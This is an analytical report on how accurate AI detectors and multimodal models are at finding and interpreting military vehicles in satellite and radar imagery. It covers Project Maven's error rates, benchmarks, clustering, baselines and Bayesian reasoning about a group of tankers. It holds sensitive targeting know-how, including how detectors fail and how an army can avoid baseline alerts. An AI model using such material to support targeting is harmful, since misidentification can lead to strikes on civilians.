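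A second image is of limited help because the detector's errors in the two images are related. A water truck that looked like a military fuel tanker in the morning will probably look like one in the afternoon. Requiring a report in both images would leave about 16 real tankers and just 1 false one only if the errors were unrelated. The false alarms are also likely to include many civilian tankers, which a person checking the image would find hardest to rule out. A different kind of source, such as drone video, would provide better evidence.

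### Scores on public images

Researchers compare detectors on public collections of labelled images. The table lists four collections that include vehicles. The first three scores are mean average precision, and the MSTAR score is the share of vehicles that the software identifies correctly.

| Collection | Images | Vehicle classes | Typical strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| xView (2018) | Satellite, 30 cm pixels | Many, including trucks with a liquid tank | About 30% over 60 classes, for the winner of its 2018 contest |
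| DOTA 1.0 (2018) | Satellite and aerial, mixed detail | "Small vehicle" and "large vehicle" | A little over 80% over 15 classes |
| FAIR1M (2021) | Satellite, 30 to 80 cm pixels | Cargo trucks, dump trucks, buses and others | Mostly under 50% over 37 classes |
| MSTAR (1990s) | Radar, 30 cm resolution | Ten types, mostly military, including one cargo truck | Over 99% |

Scores fall as the classes become more specific. DOTA labels fuel tankers, coaches and lorries all as "large vehicle", so a high score there is little evidence that a detector can find fuel tankers. xView has a class for trucks with a liquid tank, but it is one of the rarer ones, and the average over 60 classes doesn't show how well a detector handles it. That class would also include milk tankers. In later papers, researchers often test detectors on their own subsets of the public xView images, which makes their scores hard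 to compare with the contest's.

The MSTAR result makes the software look best but is probably the least informative. The US military built the collection by imaging parked vehicles with an airborne radar. Each standard test image is already cropped around one vehicle, so the software only has to name the vehicle, not find it. Training and test images mostly show vehicles on the same ground from almost the same angle. Researchers have shown that software can often name the vehicle from the surrounding ground alone, so part of the 99 percent may come from recognising the ground.

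Newer radar datasets are harder for software. ATRNet-STAR (2025) has more than 190,000 image crops of about 40 vehicle types on several kinds of terrain. Software does much worse on it when the terrain or viewing angle differs between training and testing, as it would in a war.

Several other features of benchmarks make detectors look more accurate than they are in the field. Test images often come from the same satellites, regions and seasons as the training images. Developers try many versions of a detector on the same benchmark and publish the best result. The images also tend to show places with many labelled objects, such as ports, airports and cities, whereas a military search may cover long stretches of road and farmland where almost every detection is false. Standard benchmarks don't include vehicles that people are trying to hide, and they contain little of the kind of bad weather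 that hurt Woo and Lee's detector.

The labels used to score detectors can also be wrong, because people usually draw them by looking at the same images the software processes. If a labeller mistakes a blurred box truck for a tanker, a detector that makes the same mistake is marked correct. A high score therefore measures agreement with the labellers, and finding the errors they share with the software requires checking the vehicles on the ground.

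### Maven's accuracy since 2017

Project Maven first deployed its detection software to Somalia in late 2017 to search drone video. Katrina Manson explains in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), that the software assessed each frame separately. Its confidence score for the same person could be above the threshold in one frame and below it in the next, so the box around them flickered. The software also marked everything in view, and analysts soon stopped using it.

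More than half of the detections in this early period were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. This is one of the few published figures for Maven that clearly describe precision. According to another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), the software labelled clouds in Somalia as flying school buses, and trees in Afghanistan as people the following year.

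The detectors were still sometimes useful. During one raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom no human viewer had seen. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. That is a good reason to give analysts software as a second check, but the team chose the clip because a person had struggled with it. A fair comparison would also include clips in which the person noticed someone the software missed.

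Maven began training models for satellite images in 2020. That summer, at an army base in North Carolina, a program scanned satellite images and suggested a target, which soldiers confirmed was a decommissioned tank. The system then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The test showed that the steps could work together, but detecting one tank on the army's own base provides almost no evidence about how often the detector was right.

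The best-known figures come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article. People usually quote it as finding that Maven identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. Retellings differ, however. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the 60 and 84 percent figures for "objects" rather than tanks. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) places the fall below 30 percent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, and separately mentions that snow hinders Maven. Snow seems the likelier setting, since the DeepLearning.AI summary describes training data weighted towards deserts.

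None of these accounts gives the number of test images, the threshold or the false-alarm rate. If "identified correctly" means recall, the software would find 12 out of 20 tanks and the soldiers about 17, but a commander still wouldn't know how many tractors the software had called tanks. If it means naming a tank that someone has already pointed out, the figures don't measure how well the software or the soldiers can find tanks. The soldiers also had a substantial error rate, so having a person check the software's results would not remove every mistake.

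These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and the Pentagon has since retrained or replaced many of its detectors. They still show that a model's success rate can fall by half when the scene changes.

### What has come out since 2024

Manson's 2026 book and interviews provide most of the newer evidence, though much of it concerns earlier years. *Point, click, destroy* reports, citing the book, that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines. In this example the models had to detect people, who appeared against green jungle in the Philippines instead of dusty yellow ground. The drop is about as steep as the one reported for tanks in snow, and the likely cause is the same. A network learns which patterns separate an object from its usual background, and a new background can remove the contrast it relied on.

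When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the detectors were not ready for snow or tanks. Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the US team gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Developers can therefore adapt a detector quickly when they have new images of the objects it needs to find. But a model that gets better at detecting tanks lined up on a road may improve much less at detecting tanks parked under trees.

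Retraining a single algorithm might also take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022 the Maven team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for use in Ukraine. Tanks that had lost their turrets caused further errors because they no longer matched the shapes in the training images.

According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps nonetheless used Maven to pass Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in a day. That figure doesn't show how many other detections analysts discarded, or how many of the 267 they identified correctly.

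One figure suggests that the number discarded was large. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an image covering 100 square kilometres would contain 1,000 false detections. The army's goal for a cell of 20 implies a pace of 72 seconds each, at which one person would need 20 hours to clear them. Precision can't be calculated from this figure without the number of correct detections, and the error rate probably varies between a city full of cars and an empty field. But the figure is more useful than a percentage for planning how many reviewers a unit needs.

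Results at sea and on drones were also mixed. In demonstrations, Maven algorithms trained on a large collection of images of Chinese ships recognised a Chinese destroyer some of the time. Spray on the camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the attack drones the Pentagon was developing. She attributed part of the failure to late deliveries, disputes between offices, and drone makers' preference for their own software.

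More recent official figures cover speed and volume but not error rates. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day* reports that by November 2025, NGA's models were detecting objects nearly five times faster than before and had made billions of detections. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 10 million false detections per billion.

Nobody outside the military can estimate the error rate from the results of strikes either. Comparing strikes with and without the software requires a record of which ones used it. A spokesperson for US Central Command told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether a February 2024 strike in Iraq was among those a senior official had described as AI-assisted.

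A correct detection could still lead to a harmful strike. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that the three men inside were farm labourers driving home, but the US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, a benchmark would have counted the detection as a success because there was a vehicle there.

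### "Over 90 percent" and "mature"

*AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the satellite company ICEYE and the Polish analytics firm SATIM launched a product in September 2025 that finds ships, aircraft and vehicles in radar images "with over 90 percent accuracy". The announcement gives no test conditions. "Accuracy" could refer to recall, precision or the share of known objects that the software names correctly, and each would have different consequences for a user.

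The figure also covers ships, aircraft and vehicles, which are very different kinds of object. A large ship on calm water gives a strong radar echo against a dark background, while a truck may stand among buildings, fences and other trucks. In a test with 800 ships and aircraft and 200 vehicles, software that got 97 percent of the ships and aircraft right but only 65 percent of the vehicles would still score above 90 percent overall. ICEYE's sharpest images have a resolution of 25 cm, but its new wide mode covers up to 60,000 square kilometres in one capture, and wider coverage normally means less detail. Buyers would need separate results for each type of object and imaging mode.

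Pierson argues more broadly that "the technology is mature" and that the obstacles are institutional: classified data, slow procurement and analysts who prefer to check images by hand. She points to Maven, military exercises, the war in Ukraine and commercial uses such as logistics and crop monitoring. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, hosts her paper but does not endorse it.

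Her argument is strongest for finding changes at a known site and following objects over time, where the software directs a person's attention and a false alarm mostly wastes time. Pierson sets a higher standard for targeting, which may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, while general analysis often only requires knowing that something is a tank or a truck. Labels that specific are scarce, opponents modify their equipment, and models trained on fixed data soon become outdated. She also describes an approval process that freezes a model in place, which would keep an army from updating its detector as camouflage changes.

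The evidence from Maven supports a narrower claim than hers, that detectors are mature enough to search large areas and suggest where people should look. Published results don't show that they can reliably identify a specific type of vehicle in unfamiliar terrain. Commercial success in counting crops or shipping containers doesn't prove they can, because military vehicles may be hidden and an army shouldn't accept errors that a farmer can tolerate.

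Independent tests could show more about how often the software errs, but few have been published. Academic benchmarks are independent of the suppliers, but they test other software on other images. NGA asks for some outside checking. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, describes a contract under which Maxar supplies detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking an image. Another company, Enabled Intelligence, helps to validate the models, but it works with Maxar on the contract, so it is less independent than a government laboratory or a university. The announcement includes no results. A useful public test would use images from places and dates that the developers had never seen, include large areas with no targets, and report false alarms per square kilometre as well as recall for each vehicle type.

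### MizarVision and Iran's satellite

Detectors outside the US system are no better documented. MizarVision, the Chinese start-up that posted the falsely coloured picture of Konarak, published labelled images of US forces before and during the 2026 war with Iran. The company owns no satellites. The Finnish report *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*, from Verkkouutiset, says the company uses data from the European Space Agency and six private Chinese operators. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* adds that it also bought images from Western providers. MizarVision's software labels aircraft, shelters, fuel stores, radars and concentrations of troops in the images.

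MizarVision's labels identify aircraft by type. At Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, the company counted seven E-3 radar planes and two E-11 communications aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Chinese intelligence company tracking US military assets during Iran operations*. It also reported eleven F-22 fighters at Ovda in Israel, seven parked and four on the runway, about a day before the war began. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* describes similar counts of tankers, transport planes and helicopters at Al Udeid in Qatar.

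MizarVision does not appear to have published precision or recall for any of these classes. Outsiders can check individual posts against other images, but the company chooses what to post, so they can't see the detections it discarded or the aircraft it missed. They also can't tell how many labels a person corrected before posting. Detecting an F-22 is also easier than finding the tankers beside the road, because the aircraft is about 19 m long, has a distinctive outline, and stands on bare concrete at a base where analysts already expect US aircraft.

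The US State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies on 8 May 2026 for helping Iran strike American forces. US defence intelligence officials assessed that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using such data to plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK. OECD's *Chinese AI Startup Publishes Satellite Intelligence on US Military in Middle East*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that nobody has confirmed that the posts caused the later strikes. Even if they did, the strikes wouldn't show that the software's labels were accurate, because Iran already knew where Al Udeid was and a missile can hit a base even if the software miscounted the aircraft there.

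Iran also has its own satellite with AI. Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Chinese company Chang Guang built the satellite and sold it to the Revolutionary Guard, and that Nvidia chips under US export controls helped train its software to identify military targets in images. Powerful chips let developers train larger models on more images, but a model trained mainly on air bases could still mistake a row of milk tankers for a fuel convoy.

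## What a cluster of vehicles can mean

Even if the detector has made no mistakes and all twelve detections beside the road are tanker trucks, someone or something still has to decide whether the trucks belong together. Then someone has to explain what they are doing there.

### How software groups the trucks

A cluster is a group of detections close together in space and time that analysts treat as one thing to be explained. A common way to find clusters is DBSCAN, a method from 1996 that looks for places where points are dense. To find clusters of trucks, the user chooses a distance and a minimum number of trucks. If a truck has at least that many trucks within the distance, counting itself, the software starts a cluster there and adds its neighbours. It then adds the neighbours of any new member that also meets the minimum, and stops when there are none left to add. Trucks in no cluster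 count as noise. The user doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance, so the method is useful for searching unfamiliar ground.

The result depends heavily on the distance setting. Suppose the tankers stand along the road in rows of five, four and three, with 15 m between the centres of neighbouring trucks. There is a gap of 60 m between the first two rows and 150 m between the last two, and an army lorry stands at a checkpoint 180 m beyond the last tanker. With a minimum of three trucks, DBSCAN gives these results:

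| Distance setting | What the software reports |
|---|---|
| 10 m | No clusters |
| 20 m | Three clusters, of five, four and three tankers |
| 80 m | Two clusters, of nine and three tankers |
| 200 m | One cluster of twelve tankers and an army lorry |

None of these results is an error, but an officer who sees the last one may think the army is escorting a fuel convoy, while one who sees the second may think it shows three ordinary lay-bys.

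Because the method keeps adding neighbours of neighbours, a cluster can be much longer than the distance setting. A hundred lorries queuing 50 m apart form a single cluster about 5 km long at a setting of 60 m. The same happens with time. If twelve tankers use a lay-by an hour apart, a time setting of two hours puts them all in one cluster, although no two were there together.

Developers often choose such settings by trying a range of values on labelled examples, so the settings suit whatever those examples contained. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the US software company Kitware that searches for building sites. The system discards any candidate smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. It would therefore discard twelve tankers parked side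 by side, which cover about 620 square metres.

F1, a standard test score, can hide a poor choice of settings. Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues explain in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (2023) that F1 depends on how many sites a system finds, not on their size. A system that draws huge, loose outlines can therefore score as well as one that draws tight ones. The researchers added a second measure, the share of empty ground that false alarms cover.

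### Counting the same truck twice

If two images taken an hour apart each show 12 tankers, they show at least 12 different trucks and at most 24. Software that adds up detections will report 24. An analyst can rarely determine the true number from the images alone. The highest count in any single image is the safer figure, because at least that many trucks were there at once.

A truck can also appear twice in what looks like one picture. Operators build wide images by joining strips that a satellite took at slightly different times. A truck moving at 60 km/h travels about 170 m in ten seconds, so it may show up on both sides of the join. The usual method of removing duplicate detections, deleting overlapping boxes, won't work here because the two boxes don't overlap.

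Parked trucks cause a different problem when two images are slightly misaligned. Tankers 2.5 m wide, parked side by side with 2 m gaps, repeat every 4.5 m. If the second image is shifted by that distance along the row, each truck appears where its neighbour stood. In a row of twelve, the software matches eleven trucks and reports that one has left and another has arrived, although none has moved.

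Written reports can also inflate the truck count. If a satellite, a drone and a patrol each detect the same twelve tankers, a database that stores their reports separately will list 36. A commander might then believe that a large fuel convoy is assembling.

### What is normal at this place

Analysts call what usually happens at a place its "pattern of life". They build a baseline for a given hour, day and season, and look for departures from it. For example, a lay-by might hold three to six fuel tankers on most Tuesday mornings, so twelve would look unusual. But twelve would be normal during the harvest, when farms buy more diesel and the lay-by might hold nine to fourteen.

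Pierson argues that China's advantage in monitoring the South China Sea comes from noticing changes early, not from classifying every vessel perfectly. That is a good reason to use a baseline to decide where to look, but it leaves open what a change means.

Building the baseline is hard. In the image archive that Goldberg and colleagues describe, the satellites sharp enough to show a tanker photographed a given place once every one to six months. The satellites that passed daily had pixels of 3 to 5 m, too coarse to show a tanker. The sharper satellites therefore gave at most twelve useful images a year, of which one or two would fall on a Tuesday. McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) say in *Smartflow* that their company, BlackSky, can monitor a chosen site up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk. But someone has to order those images before the tankers arrive, and the images don't show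 what is normal at night.

Even a good baseline produces false alerts. If software counts vehicles at 1,000 lay-bys once a day and flags any count in the top 1 percent for that place, it will flag about ten a day when nothing unusual is happening.

Unusual traffic does not by itself show hostile purpose. A broken pipeline, a closed bridge or a rumour of higher prices can double the number of tankers at a stop. War causes all of these, so a system that compares traffic with a peacetime baseline will flag civilian vehicles across a whole region just when commanders are most likely to read them as military. Unusual traffic supports a military explanation only to the extent that this explanation makes it more likely than the others do. An army can also avoid an alert by refuelling at the same civilian depot every week until its visits become part of the baseline.

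Baselines work best where little activity is expected and changes are slow. *WATCH* (Tadesse, Bartette and colleagues, 2026) scores month-to-month departures from the baseline at archaeological sites, where almost any new digging is worth a visit. Baselines work less well on a busy road near a front line, where activity is normal and changes quickly.

### Rival explanations for a dozen tankers

The table lists five explanations and the evidence that would help to tell them apart. Much of that evidence has to come from drone video, people on the ground or records.

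| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Military refuelling point | Army vehicles arrive, take fuel and leave; guards; trucks spaced out to limit damage from an attack | Only civilian vehicles take fuel over several days |
| Civilian depot | Fixed tanks, loading equipment and a fence in images from before the war; business records | No fixed equipment; trucks that have never used the site before |
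| Border queue | A line facing a crossing, with other kinds of lorry in it; a queue that shrinks when the crossing opens | No crossing on the road, or one that has been shut for months |
| Fuel smuggling | Transfers into drums, pickups or boats, often at night; a large price difference across the border | Regular daytime deliveries to licensed stations |
| Water distribution | People with containers; a water authority's or aid agency's delivery schedule; damaged mains nearby | Vehicles taking on fuel from the trucks |

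Several of these can be true at once. A civilian depot may sell to the army and to farmers on the same day, and smugglers may sell to soldiers. The vehicles may also belong to a haulage firm whose drivers have stopped to eat, which may be the most common explanation.

For such cases, analysts can use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst writes down every plausible explanation before favouring any, lists the evidence, and judges how well each item fits each explanation. An item that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The analyst then tries to rule explanations out, provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it, and notes which items the conclusion depends on.

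In the tanker example, the software called the group a possible military refuelling point because a front line was a few kilometres away. But a nearby front line fits the other explanations nearly as well. Shelling breaks water mains, so people near a front need water deliveries. Fighting closes crossings, which lengthens queues, and it raises the price of fuel, which attracts smugglers. The detail that most impresses an officer may therefore do little to show which explanation is right. A hose running from a tanker to an armoured vehicle would be much stronger evidence of military refuelling.

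The method also requires the analyst to consider what evidence is missing. If the trucks are supplying an armoured brigade, armoured vehicles should come and go. Two hours of drone video without any would weaken that explanation but not rule it out, because the brigade might refuel only after dark.

Heuer's method can't select an explanation that nobody has listed. Although the method is popular, the few controlled experiments with analysts have not clearly shown that it makes their judgements more accurate. Its main value here may be that it requires someone to list "water distribution" next to "military refuelling point" before a commander sees either.

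### Calculating the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The new odds of an explanation are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose that 1 in 20 groups of tankers in the region is a military refuelling point, so the odds that a given group is one are 1 to 19. One group is on a known supply road, and refuelling points are four times as likely as other groups to be on such a road. The odds rise to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17 percent. A drone crew then reports a military escort, which refuelling points are ten times as likely as other groups to have. The odds rise to 40 to 19, or about 68 percent.

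The same calculation is easier to follow with 2,000 groups of tankers. Of the refuelling points, 80 percent are on supply roads, and half of those have an escort. Of the other groups, 20 percent are on supply roads, and 5 percent of those have an escort.

| | Refuelling points | Other groups | Share that are refuelling points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| On a supply road | 80 | 380 | 17% |
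| On a supply road, with an escort reported | 40 | 19 | 68% |

Two fairly strong pieces of evidence raise the probability from 5 to 68 percent, but nearly a third of the groups that look like this are something else.

The second step works only if the escort report is separate evidence, so that false reports of an escort are just as rare at civilian stops on supply roads as at civilian stops elsewhere. That is plausible if a drone crew watched the escort arrive, but much less so if the report came from the same satellite image and the same detector. Supply roads carry many large lorries, and a detector may mistake some of them for army trucks. If it reports an escort beside a quarter of the civilian groups on these roads, instead of 1 in 20, 95 civilian groups appear to have one. Only 40 of the 135 groups with a reported escort are then refuelling points, or about 30 percent.

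The map may show a supply road only because the detector marked army trucks on it that morning, and those same trucks may now be counted as the "escort". The second item then adds no evidence to the first, and the probability should stay at 17 percent. If the detector mislabelled the trucks, neither item is evidence, and the probability should go back to 5 percent. An officer who reads "on a supply road, with military escort" cannot tell these cases apart without knowing where each item came from.

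To avoid the mistake, an analyst can ask how often civilian stops that have the first item also have the second. If nobody knows, multiplying by ten is a guess.

The base rate matters here as it does for a detector. If only 1 group in 100 is a refuelling point, the same two items of independent evidence give a 29 percent probability that this group is one. If 1 in 5 is, the probability is 91 percent. The base rate has to come from records of what earlier groups of tankers turned out to be, not from the image, and those records exist only if someone went back to check.

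Evidence can also lower the probability that a cluster is a refuelling point. Suppose a drone watches for an hour and sees no army vehicle take fuel. If that happens at 30 percent of refuelling points and at nearly all other stops, the probability falls from 68 percent to about 39 percent. A system that only adds up suspicious signs would leave it at 68 percent.

### Inferring an activity from repeated images

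The largest public research effort on this problem focuses on buildings rather than trucks. In 2021 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began its Space-Based Machine Automated Recognition Technique (SMART) programme. IARPA's *SMART* page describes the aim as finding and following processes such as construction or crop growth in images from many satellites. Heavy construction was the first test case, and the programme was to investigate whether the approach would transfer to other processes.

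WIRED's *Spotting Objects From Space Is Easy. This Challenge Is Harder* (2022) explains why detecting objects isn't enough to identify an activity. Software can find all the dump trucks in an area, but they also drive on motorways and park outside their owners' homes. Bare earth where plants used to grow might mean a new foundation or felled trees. "It's an activity. It's not just an object," said Jack Cooper, the programme's manager. Similarly, detecting tankers isn't enough to show that they are refuelling other vehicles.

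SMART's developers therefore had to find each building site, outline it, date it, and say whether it was in preparation, under construction or finished. Goldberg and colleagues, who ran the tests, describe a main set of 1,174 construction sites and 516 sites of other large changes, such as golf courses and solar farms. They kept 8 of the 25 regions hidden from the developers. Their measures included a combined precision and recall score, false alarms per unit of area, and the error in the dates. This is a much better test than most vehicle detectors face, because it covers whole regions and includes changes that look similar but don't count.

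The labels have limits, though. Official records of construction were often incomplete or unavailable, so the labellers had to find the sites in images, as labellers do for vehicle benchmarks. The programme planned to use a more detailed set of construction phases, but dropped the plan because people could not reliably tell many of them apart in the available images. When two groups labelled the same 50 sites, they agreed substantially but not completely. If trained people struggle to tell the stages of construction apart, they are unlikely to find it easier to tell what a parked truck is for.

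The developers have published few results. Crall and colleagues report that Kitware's F1 score for finding sites rose over 18 months, including in the hidden regions. An outside team did the scoring, so this is good evidence of progress. McVicar and colleagues show eight image sequences from Florida and New Zealand in which BlackSky's software outlined construction, but they held back numerical scores until the programme released its labels. Because the developers chose these sequences themselves, they show that the software can work, but not how often it does.

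Much of this also may not carry over to tankers. The average construction project in the main set lasted about two years, and the median site had 35 labelled observations, whereas a lunch stop might appear in one image or none. In its first search, Kitware's system combines each satellite's images from a whole year into one by taking the median value of each pixel. This removes clouds and passing shadows, and would also remove the tankers.

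The programme later turned to what it called transient activities. Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview* gives Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, and Renaissance fairs as examples. These events are closer to the tankers in duration, but they still fill large areas for days, on dates anyone can look up.

SMART's tests also don't cover whether a building has a military purpose, which matters for a strike. Its categories include factories, shops, flats, schools and churches, with no separate class for military buildings. A system could get a perfect score by finding and dating every new warehouse without indicating whether an army would use it.

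Researchers have begun to put such questions to language models. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) turns SMART's labels into questions and answers for training a multimodal model. It pairs images of the same site, producing about 2.3 million comparison examples from 21,837 images of 730 sites. The pairs add less than their number suggests, because a few heavily photographed sites can dominate the training, much as one detector's repeated reports can dominate an analyst's calculation. A site with 250 images yields 31,125 pairs, while a site with three images yields three.

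Ramirez and colleagues hope that such models will eventually infer intent, but they present no final test results and don't claim that the system is ready for use. Their SMART labels can show whether a model identified the right type of building, phase of work or location. To test whether it had correctly inferred why someone was building there, they would need a record of the real reason, which the labels don't contain.

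## How multimodal models read satellite images and maps

A multimodal model asked what the twelve tankers are doing beside the road will nearly always answer. The answer's reliability depends first on how much of the image reaches the part of the model that generates the text.

### How an image becomes text

Most multimodal models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares, called patches, and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, which are words and word fragments. The language model processes the image tokens together with the analyst's question and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It adds one token to the answer and repeats this until the answer is complete.

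In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) give the sizes of these parts in LLaVA-NeXT, an open model they adapted for radar images. The encoder has about 306 million adjustable numbers, the connector 21 million and the language model 7.3 billion. The language model, which writes the text, is about 24 times as large as the encoder, which first processes the image. The patches are 14 pixels square, so a small radar image 128 pixels wide becomes 100 patches.

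Developers often prepare the encoder with CLIP, a training method OpenAI published in 2021. It trains the encoder to represent each picture with numbers closer to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. A caption such as "trucks parked beside a road" fits five trucks as well as twelve, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve the count.

### Why a truck can vanish

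A square satellite image 10,000 pixels wide, with 30 cm pixels, covers 3 km of ground on each side. Dividing it into patches 14 pixels wide would produce about 510,000 patches, far more than most models can process at once, so software shrinks the image first. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GeoScope* that a model takes in a few million pixels per image, so each side of such a scene shrinks at least fivefold. A car that was 15 pixels long is then only two or three pixels long.

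A tanker truck that covered 40 by 8 pixels now covers 8 by less than 2, about 7 percent of one patch. Twelve of them parked side by side form a strip about 35 by 8 pixels, or two and a half patches long, with gaps little more than a pixel wide. The language model may still get enough information to mention vehicles beside the road, but it has little from which to count them.

The usual remedy is to crop the area around the trucks from the original file and give the model that crop at full detail. The same strip is then about 12 patches long and 3 deep. The added detail makes a large difference to some questions. Deng and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on large aerial scenes. They got much better results than other researchers had reported for the model, mainly because they supplied a larger version of each image. Its accuracy was 74 percent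 on questions about position, compared with 56 percent in the other researchers' results, and 64 percent compared with 48 on questions about colour. On counting, it was only 25 percent compared with 21.

Cropping also has drawbacks. Someone or something has to choose where to crop, and a tight crop of the trucks may leave out the fuel depot next door. Models also report objects in empty crops. When Deng and colleagues asked for the number of vehicles, ships or storage tanks in parts of images that contained none, the models' average answers ranged from 0.8 to 2.4, with Qwen3-VL-8B averaging about 1.5. Covering a scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels takes about 400 crops of 512 by 512 pixels, so at its average rate Qwen3-VL-8B would report about 600 vehicles in an empty scene. The rate on open farmland may be lower, since the empty parts in the test came from images that had real objects elsewhere.

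### Photographs, map screenshots and lists of detections

A photograph gives the model the most information about a group of trucks, but the model may miss some, merge two into one or report a guard post that isn't there. An ordinary image file also doesn't include its scale, so unless the analyst supplies the ground sample distance, the model has to estimate sizes from familiar objects such as cars and road lanes.

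A screenshot of a map shows symbols where a satellite image would show trucks. On NATO maps, a blue rectangle marks a friendly unit, a red diamond a hostile one and a green square a neutral one, and a smaller sign inside can distinguish a fuel unit from a water unit. Shrinking the screenshot may blur the smaller sign but leave the red diamond clear. The diamond reflects someone's earlier judgement that the unit is hostile. If the model calls the trucks hostile because of the diamond, an analyst may mistake its answer for independent confirmation.

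Scale causes further errors. At 1:50,000, one centimetre on the map is 500 m on the ground. If the screenshot appears at half size, one centimetre is 1 km, but the label still reads 1:50,000. A drawn scale bar stays correct because it shrinks with the map. Symbols are also much larger than the objects they mark. At full size, a 5 mm symbol on this map covers 250 m, so two symbols can touch while the vehicles are far apart.

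None of the benchmarks discussed below tests military map symbols. The closest evidence comes from questions that ask for the direction from one object to another in an aerial image, where coloured rectangles mark both objects. Deng and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only about two thirds of the time, although the positions of the rectangles are enough to work out the answer.

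A structured list of detections is plain text giving a class, a confidence score and coordinates for each truck. The model doesn't have to find the trucks, and no image has to be shrunk, but the detector's mistakes carry over. The model can also confuse the order of the coordinates, since some file formats put longitude first and people usually write latitude first. Swapping the two moves a point at 48° north, 37° east from eastern Ukraine to north-western Iran.

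A model is most likely to invent a purpose for the objects in an image when it works from a list of detections, because the list has no details of the scene that could contradict the invention. Given twelve rows labelled "tanker truck" and a note about a nearby front line, the model can invent a paragraph about an armoured brigade's fuel supply.

### Counting from above

Deng and colleagues tested how many objects a model can count in an aerial image. They cut 480 crops from images in DOTA, a public collection used to test detectors, and asked eight open models to count one class of object in each crop. The crops contained from one to more than 160 cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks. The researchers tested Qwen3-VL-8B on a second set of the same size.

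Its average error stayed within 15 percent for up to five objects. Beyond that it increasingly undercounted, and above 160 objects its answers were 57 percent too low on average. Many answers were round numbers, such as 10 for a crop with 33 vehicles. Most of the other models also began to undercount by more than 20 percent at between six and ten objects, so twelve tankers are already too many for most of these models to count well. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to list every object before counting did not help significantly with sets of up to 20, and neither did using a version trained to reason at length.

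Larger views made the problem worse. In 256-pixel crops that the researchers had enlarged threefold, the model counted up to 160 objects with an average error of at most 21 percent. In 2,048-pixel crops, it fell short no matter how many objects there were.

GeoScope, the researchers' own system, uses this result to decide when to crop. If the model counts more than five objects in a view, the software splits the view, has the model count each part and adds up the answers. It also splits a shrunken view if the model found nothing in it. On the second set of crops, this reduced the median error from 50 to 33 percent, but the share of counts within 20 percent of the truth rose only from 27 to 35 percent, so about two in three were still off by more than that. The test covered only open models, and commercial models may have different limits.

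A model's score on a multiple-choice test can depend on which answer options are included. In one set of 1,226 counting questions, every question includes the option that the image doesn't show the number. That option is correct for only five questions, but four models chose it for 18 to 57 percent of the questions Deng and colleagues tested. Removing it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 25 to 36 percent without changing how the model processes images. Guessing among the four remaining numbers would score about 25 percent.

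### Locating objects, and whether overhead training helps

A model that counts tankers in an image should also be able to locate them. *GeoSolver* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short description of an object in an overhead image and asked for the coordinates of a box around it. Commercial models' boxes typically overlapped the correct ones by less than 15 percent, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. At 15 percent, two boxes of the same size share about a quarter of each box's area.

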